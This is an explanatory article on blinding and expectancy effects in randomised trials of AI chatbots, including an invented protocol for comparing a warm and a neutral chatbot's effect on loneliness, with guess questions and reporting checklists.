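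Even with neutral arm labels, analysts will soon see which arm is which if their file contains warmth ratings or the length of replies. The team should withhold those columns until the main analysis is finished.

Staff expectations also matter. Participants in PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, could not be blinded. Its analysis plan, *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*, included reporting what staff in each role expected, which treatment participants had preferred, how often they got a different one, and whether the statisticians had learned the treatment assignments. A chatbot trial could easily collect all of this.

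### Keeping the AI unaware

A human guide's instructions can vary with what the guide knows about the groups. An AI guide can work without that information, as it did in *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues, 2025). In that trial, 100 healthy volunteers watched an 11.5-minute film of distressing scenes, such as accidents and violence, rested, and then recalled the worst moments. Fifty of them, chosen at random, then played a falling-block puzzle game for 15 minutes, concentrating on rotating the pieces in their minds, while the others listened to a podcast about classical piano. The game is meant to compete with the visual memories before they stabilise.

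GPT-4 instructed the participants in text conversations. It explained each step, asked people to summarise it, and corrected them if they left something out. Its instructions did not mention that there were two groups, and it had no access to earlier conversations. Only the conversation about the game had a prompt specific to one group.

This mattered most at the end of the session, when the guide explained what counts as an intrusive memory and how to record one in a diary. A human guide who knew who had played the game might have defined intrusive memories more strictly for those people, which would have lowered their count. Two human raters scored the quality of the instructions almost identically in the two groups, at 4.02 and 4.00 out of 6. Over the following week, the game group recorded an average of 11.6 intrusive memories and the podcast group 21.0, a difference of 0.49 standard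 deviations.

Blinding the AI did not blind the participants. The consent form told them they would be randomly assigned to an intervention group or an active control group, but neither the form nor the advertisements described the tasks. Even so, participants given careful instructions to rotate blocks mentally may have thought they were in the intervention group, and those who listened to a piano podcast may have suspected they were in the control group. The survey after the session asked about the guide and the software, but not which group participants thought they were in. Because participants counted their own memories, their beliefs about their group may explain part of the difference between groups.

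The game group also had one more conversation with the guide than the podcast group, which read its task instructions on a web page instead. According to deBettencourt and colleagues, this extra verbal activity is more likely to have reduced the game's measured effect than increased it, because verbal tasks generally did not reduce intrusive memories in earlier research.

When the chatbot is itself the treatment, its instructions must specify the style being tested, but they can leave out the other version, the hypothesis and the outcome measures. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the assistant also received no information about the participant's initial decision, so it could not adjust its arguments to that decision. A separate assistant, identical for everyone and with no access to group assignments, can handle reminders, questionnaires and technical problems.

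### Finding conversations that leak the assignment

A leak is a reply that reveals more than the trait under test, such as "other people in this study have a less friendly assistant". Before the trial, testers should try to provoke leaks by asking both versions whether other versions exist, what their instructions are and what the study is about. Both versions should give the same honest answer, such as that the team will explain the design at the end.

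During the trial, software can search every conversation for words such as "group", "version" and "study", and someone outside the analysis team can read a random sample from each arm. If that person reads 300 conversations and finds no leak, the true rate of leaks is probably below 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/300). The team should also check that each participant received replies from the assigned version throughout, since a software error could switch someone between arms.

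People who saw a leak should stay in the main analysis, because removing them would undo the randomisation. The team can report the number of leaks in each arm and test whether the result changes under different assumptions about these participants.

### Behavioural outcomes

Participants can bias their questionnaire answers more easily than a record of what they did. Earlier research had relied on people's own reports of whether they checked a chatbot's answers, so Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the websites people visited while checking. They found that people agreed more often with a wrong answer from a warm chatbot than with one from a neutral chatbot.

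Measures of attitudes and actions may also give different results. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants read experts' advice on a flood-defence budget and then talked to one of four assistants, all of which argued against it. Warmth on its own reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts, but made no detectable difference to their decisions. In every arm, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Measuring only confidence would not have shown how readily people followed all four assistants.

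Politeness and a wish to please the researchers affect behavioural measures, such as a log of visited pages, less than they affect satisfaction scores. Participants' beliefs about which chatbot they have can still change their behaviour, since someone who thinks she has the better one may check its answers less.

### Equal credibility, several doses and crossover designs

If participants will recognise their arm, researchers can try to present both arms as equally promising. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes a diet trial whose investigators told staff and participants that both diets followed healthy principles and that some experts considered each one superior. Participants knew which diet they were on but had no obvious reason to feel disappointed with it. A chatbot team could likewise describe its versions as "conversational" and "focused", and check in a pilot whether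 people expect equal benefit from both.

Using several doses, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, makes it harder for participants in the middle of the range to tell which dose they received. Belief can still affect the results, because it may rise with the dose. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, where participants prepared their own capsules, they guessed what they had taken more accurately at higher doses, and clearly beat chance only above the equivalent of about 12 micrograms of LSD. A steady rise in benefit across doses could therefore reflect rising expectancy. The most informative comparison is between two doses that produce the same expectancy but different outcomes.

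In a crossover trial, each person uses both versions in random order. Comparing people with themselves reduces the number of participants needed. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs only (1 − 0.6)/2, or a fifth, as many people as a parallel-group trial for the same precision. But anyone who has used both versions can easily tell which is warmer. If this raises the belief gap from 0.2 to 0.8, a belief effect of 0.40 adds 0.32 to the estimated effect instead of 0.08, so the estimate is more biased despite its greater precision. A bond with the first chatbot, or disappointment at losing it, may also carry over into the second period.

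Crossover designs are better suited to pilot studies that test what people can notice. For the main trial of a visible style, parallel groups are usually better.

### A protocol for a warm and a neutral chatbot

This invented trial tests whether a warm conversational style reduces loneliness in adults over four weeks. Its main result is the total effect among people who know only that there are two versions. A planned sensitivity analysis estimates the effect with beliefs held equal.

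Both versions use the same dated model snapshot, memory, name, interface and reply delay. Their instructions differ only in the passages on tone. The warm version acknowledges feelings and uses friendly language, and the neutral one is polite and matter-of-fact. The warm version also varies its greetings, unlike the one in *Personalized to Persuade*, which had only three. Both have instructions not to flatter. Before the trial, the team sends the two versions the same 200 messages and compares the replies for advice, length, readability and agreement with false statements.

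In a pilot, 120 people try both versions in random order and rate each version's warmth, competence and expected benefit. The main trial goes ahead if people find the warm version clearly warmer and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in expected benefit lies within 0.3 standard deviations of zero. This is a strict test, because trying both versions makes the differences more obvious.

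The consent form reads: "You will use one of two versions of a chatbot. They differ in how they write. We don't know which is more helpful, and we will tell you at the end which one you had." A server then assigns about 400 of the 800 participants to each arm. That gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations even if 15% drop out.

| When | What the team measures |
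|---|---|
| Before assignment | Loneliness, mood, hopes for the chatbot, use of other chatbots |
| After the first conversation | Mood and expected benefit; a random quarter also answer a short guess question |
| Every week | Loneliness, use of other chatbots, contact with other participants |
| End of week four | Loneliness first, then expected benefit, the full guess question and ratings of warmth |
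| The following two weeks | Whether people keep using the chatbot without payment |

The short question is "Do you think you have the version that the researchers expect to help more?" Participants can answer yes, no or can't tell. The question could make them think about the other arm, so it does not mention warmth and only 200 people see it. With a sample of 200, the team can estimate the early belief gap to within about 0.14.

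The full guess question has five parts:

1. "One version had instructions to sound friendly and the other to sound neutral. Which did you have?" (Friendly, neutral, don't know)
2. For those who don't know: "If you had to choose, which would you say?"
3. "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?"
4. "What was your main reason?" (The replies, a change in how I felt, something I read or heard, only a guess)
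5. "Which version do you think the researchers expected to help more?"

*The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, a case study of psychedelic microdosing, provides a questionnaire that asks participants to guess which treatment they received and to say what they based the guess on.

Interviewers, support staff and analysts don't know the assignments. The analysts compare everyone in the arms the server assigned them to, without adjusting for guesses. Suppose the warm arm does better by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.35) and the early belief gap is 0.25. If the belief effect were 0.40, the gap would account for 0.10 of the difference. The remaining 0.10 would have an interval from about −0.05 to 0.25, before allowing for uncertainty about the gap. The team could then report that assigning people to the warm chatbot reduced loneliness, but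 not that warmth would have reduced it if beliefs had been equal across the arms.

The team needs two guidelines to report the trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items for all randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, an extension of the 2010 edition of CONSORT that adds 14 items about the AI, none of them on blinding.

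| What the team reports | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|
| Who was unaware of the assignments, by what method, and how similar the two versions were | *CONSORT 2025 statement* |
| Whether recruiters had access to the assignment sequence | *CONSORT 2025 statement* |
| Known breaches of blinding, including leaks in conversations | *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* |
| The model version and any change during the trial | Liu and colleagues |
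| How the software handled users' messages, and what it produced | Liu and colleagues |
| Errors in the replies and how the team found them | Liu and colleagues |
| Whether others can use the chatbot or its code | Liu and colleagues |
| All answers to the guess questions, by arm | Optional, but in full if the team asked |
| Early expectancy by arm, and the sensitivity analysis | On neither checklist |

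The team should also publish both sets of instructions and sample replies to the 200 test messages, so readers can judge how noticeable the difference in style was.
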